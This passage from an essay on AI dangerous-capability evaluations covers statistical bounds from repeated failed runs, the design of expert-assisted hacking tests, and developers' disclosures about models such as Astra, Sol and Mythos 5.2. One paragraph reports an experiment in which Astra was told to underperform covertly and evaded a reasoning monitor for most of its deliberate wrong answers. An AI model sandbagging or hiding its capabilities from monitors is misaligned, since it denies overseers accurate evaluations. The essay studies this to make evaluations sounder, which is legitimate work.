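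If an expert team succeeds with the agent, the developer can still claim that the agent fails alone and with a non-expert, but only if it has tested both, since neither claim can be inferred from the other. Showing that the agent fails alone, with a non-expert or with an expert team is not a measurement of uplift.

The claim should also name the model version, the harness and the date, because a better harness would put the claim out of date. Redwood Research restricts its analysis of elicitation to "stationary" deployments, in which the model and its environment stay the same.

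Sometimes the evidence supports no inability claim at all, as when OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

### How much a series of failures can show

If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent runs in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound |
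|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten runs in a row about once in 20 tries, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper limit after ten failures. For larger numbers of runs, 3/*n* is a good approximation of this limit. Some evaluators use a two-sided 95% interval instead, which gives an upper limit of 31% for ten failures, so a report should specify which interval it uses.

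Even a 5% limit may be too high for an attacker who can make many attempts, so the developer should choose the limit with that attacker in mind.

Published tests often have far fewer than 59 runs. OpenAI reported in Sol's system card that the model failed all ten runs on AISI's more secure simulated network. These results put an upper bound of 26% on the agent's success rate without human help. AISI noted that its simulated networks are simpler and smaller than real company networks, so the figure does not apply directly to a real attack.

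Sol failed nine of the Elite challenges set by Irregular, which puts an upper bound of 28% on the share of similar challenges it could solve. Astra failed seven, and its upper bound is 35%, higher only because it faced fewer challenges. Both bounds assume that Irregular's challenges are a fair sample. They do not show how often a model would succeed if it kept trying the same challenge.

The formula also assumes that the agent tries as hard in the test as it would for an attacker. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The experiment does not show that Astra hides its ability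 unprompted.

Redwood Research uses the term "generalization-bounding elicitation" for testing whether conditions in real use could bring out behaviour that the evaluation missed, and treats this as a separate problem from matching human attackers. An expert working with the agent might notice that it keeps missing an obvious step, but might also take this for an ordinary mistake. Adding experts therefore does not remove the need for generalization-bounding elicitation.

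### Why thirty runs by three experts are not thirty independent runs

If three experts each steer the agent ten times and all 30 runs fail, the formula gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate, but this bound is valid only if the runs are independent. An expert who doesn't know how the backup program stores passwords will probably not know it on the tenth attempt either. The expert also learns the layout of the network, so later runs no longer represent an attacker's first try.

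Statisticians often correct for this by estimating an effective number of runs:

effective runs = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of runs per expert, and *ρ* measures how similar one expert's results are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than results from different experts) to 1 (always the same). With *ρ* = 0.5, the 30 runs count as about 5.5 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 9.5% to about 42%. With *ρ* = 1, they count as only three, and the bound is 63%.

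When every run fails, the results give no information about *ρ*, the correlation between runs by the same expert. Evaluators can estimate *ρ* from practice tasks on which some experts succeed, or they can take the cautious approach and treat all of an expert's runs as one observation. Ten experts with one run each therefore usually provide better evidence than one expert with ten runs at the same total cost.

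Even ten experts may say little about the best one. Suppose one expert in 20 knows a technique that always works with the agent, and the others never succeed. The chance that a random sample includes at least one of these experts is:

- three experts: 14%
- ten experts: 40%
- 59 experts: 95%

An attacker who recruits carefully will look for unusually skilled helpers, and the most skilled people may not be available to the evaluators. The developer should therefore describe the experts it tested and avoid phrases such as "even experts cannot". It could also look for the best helpers by holding a qualifying round on other networks and inviting the top teams. Those teams' failures would be stronger evidence about very skilled attackers, but their success rate would not represent that of ordinary professionals.

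### Designing an expert-steered evaluation

To support the claim about penetration testers, the developer first has to recruit helpers who match the attacker it has in mind. It should write its selection criteria into the claim, because "security expert" could mean someone who audits company policies or someone who writes exploits. The helpers should not have designed the network or seen it before.

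The helpers then need practice with the agent on other networks. It is better to require a standard of performance than a fixed number of hours, though hours are easy to report. For example, each team might have to use the agent to complete a practice network that the agent usually fails to complete alone.

Practice also exposes faulty tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but open only to approved organisations. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the system card on an exercise in which scientists worked with Mythos 5.2. The teams reported "significant operational issues", some of which may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model. Losing two hours to a faulty tool would take up an eighth of a 16-hour test.

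The teams should use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an inability claim has to hold without safeguards. Refusals can change the conclusion. In a test of practical laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 90% when it counted them as right.

#### Permitted help and the log

Evaluators have to decide in advance what the helpers may do. If the claim covers skilled attackers, the helpers should be free to do anything those attackers could do, including installing tools, giving hints and carrying out steps by hand, but they should not ask the network's designers for advice. OpenAI set the opposite rule for the experts in its tests of Astra, because it wanted to know what Astra could do alone.

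A team that is free to work by hand may break into the network with hardly any use of the agent. The team's success would then refute the claim as worded but show little about the model. Evaluators need a log to recognise such cases, as well as the controls that separate the model's contribution from the helper's.

The harness can record every message and command automatically, and the helper can add a brief reason for each. Part of a log might look like this:

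| Time | State of the agent | What the helper did | Kind of help | Helper's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h 10 | Has repeated a failed login 40 times | Told it to try the office computers | Change of strategy | 4 |
| 9 h 45 | Has opened the backup folder and left it | Told it to read the settings file there | Hint | 6 |
| 17 h 20 | Has lost its network scanner in a crash | Restarted the scanner | Repair | 1 |
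| 26 h 05 | Reports that it has found the string | Recognised a decoy and sent it back | Check of the result | 15 |

These four interventions took 26 minutes. The log should separately record the time the helper spent watching. Two reviewers should classify the interventions without consulting each other.

#### Hours and stopping rules

The claim includes the limit "within 40 hours", so the evaluators have to define which hours count. They might allow 40 hours of the team's working time and let the agent continue overnight, with a separate limit on tokens. The clock should stop if the test network breaks down.

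A run ends when a script confirms the string or when the team reaches a limit. If a team gives up after 15 hours, its run does not support a claim about 40 hours. The evaluators could ask the team to continue, or report the shorter time and recruit a replacement. They should publish every run they started, including abandoned ones.

The time limit can decide the result. Astra needed 29 hours for its first browser exploit and 12 more for the official release. With a 24-hour limit, OpenAI would have recorded a failure. With a 40-hour limit, it would have stopped an hour before the exploit worked on the official release. If a team is still making progress at the end, the evaluators should let it continue and report any late success separately. A success at hour 45 would not refute a claim that the team could not succeed within 40 hours, but it would show that the claim offers little reassurance,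 since five more hours were enough.

The definition of success also has to suit the claim. ExploitGym, a benchmark that OpenAI used for Astra, credits an exploit only if the model used the intended flaw. That makes scores comparable, but an attacker would use a different flaw if it worked. A test for an inability claim should count any route that could also exist outside the test environment.

#### Autonomous runs alongside

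The developer should start with autonomous runs on the same network, with the same model, harness and token limit. If the agent succeeds alone, a team could get the same result by letting it work, so the developer can abandon the claim about expert teams without paying for 800 hours of testing. If all 59 autonomous runs fail, the developer can make the claim about the agent alone and then bring in the experts, who should not see the transcripts of those runs.

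Ten teams of two would spend 1,200 hours, including 20 hours of practice per person. A large developer could do this before a major release, but probably not for every update. Between major releases, the developer could repeat the autonomous runs and bring the experts back if the agent starts getting further in them.

### What developers and institutes disclose

Published evaluations usually describe the model's working conditions in more detail than the helper's. OpenAI's account of Astra's browser and operating-system tests is among the clearest about what people were allowed to do. It also gives the harness, the maximum number of subagents and the hours the agent took. But it does not give:

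- the number of experts or the hours they spent;
- the total number of targets and attempts;
- a count or log of interventions.

The card says that Astra received "minimal human interaction besides an initial prompt", so there may have been some. The card includes confidence intervals for some automated tests but not for these runs.

These omissions matter less than they would in an inability claim, because a working exploit proves the capability exists, even if many other attempts failed. The missing intervention count is more important, because the threshold requires the model to work without human intervention.

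The name of the tests could also mislead readers. Two days before the card came out, OpenAI called the same work "expert-led assessments" without explaining what the experts did. A reader could easily have concluded that experts guided Astra to the exploits, which OpenAI had forbidden.

The July card for Sol has a more serious gap, because it reports a failure. OpenAI carefully limited its summary to autonomous attacks. In the main test behind that summary, Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity in any of the software projects in their standard configurations. OpenAI does not say how many projects it tested or how many campaigns it ran. If three independent campaigns all failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per campaign would be 63%. If 30 failed, it would be 9.5%. OpenAI also does not say who redirected the campaigns, or how often.

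OpenAI then applied the result to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they scored lower than Sol on other tests. This inference is reasonable for autonomous attacks but less certain for assisted ones, because the gap between a strong and a weak model can narrow when people work with them.

AISI discloses the conditions of its automated tests more fully. For its hacking puzzles, it averages results over five runs per model, each with up to 50 million tokens. For its 32-step network, it estimates how long a person would need. Nobody helps the agent in these tests, so the results can support only a claim about the agent alone. Five failures on one puzzle would leave an upper bound of 45% on the agent's success rate, although an average over many puzzles is more precise.

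Developers disclose more about participants in biology. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic reports expert red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests under separate headings, which makes it easier to see what kind of evidence supports a conclusion. The Mythos 5.2 exercise had a 16-hour limit and two scenarios with 16 participants each, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare earths. A team of phage experts wrote the highest-rated report, but no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

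Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the phage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. These findings are based on opinion rather than a control group, and people may misjudge what they could have done alone.

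Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological weapons, but he wants to know what score would have changed its decision. Without such a score, no result can clearly refute the claim that the model is below the threshold. The samples are also small. If the 16 participants in a scenario worked in pairs and all eight pairs failed, the success rate for similar teams could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

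Anthropic described its overall judgement of Mythos 5's chemical and biological risk as much less clear than for earlier models. In June, it judged that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Naming these actors is more informative than reporting a simple pass, because it shows readers which attackers the inability claim is weakest for.

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into, their configurations and how the exploits worked, because some systems may remain unpatched. But disclosing the number of experts, their years of experience, the hours they worked and the number of times they intervened would help attackers little. Anthropic published similar estimates about the operators of GTG-1002 in 2025.
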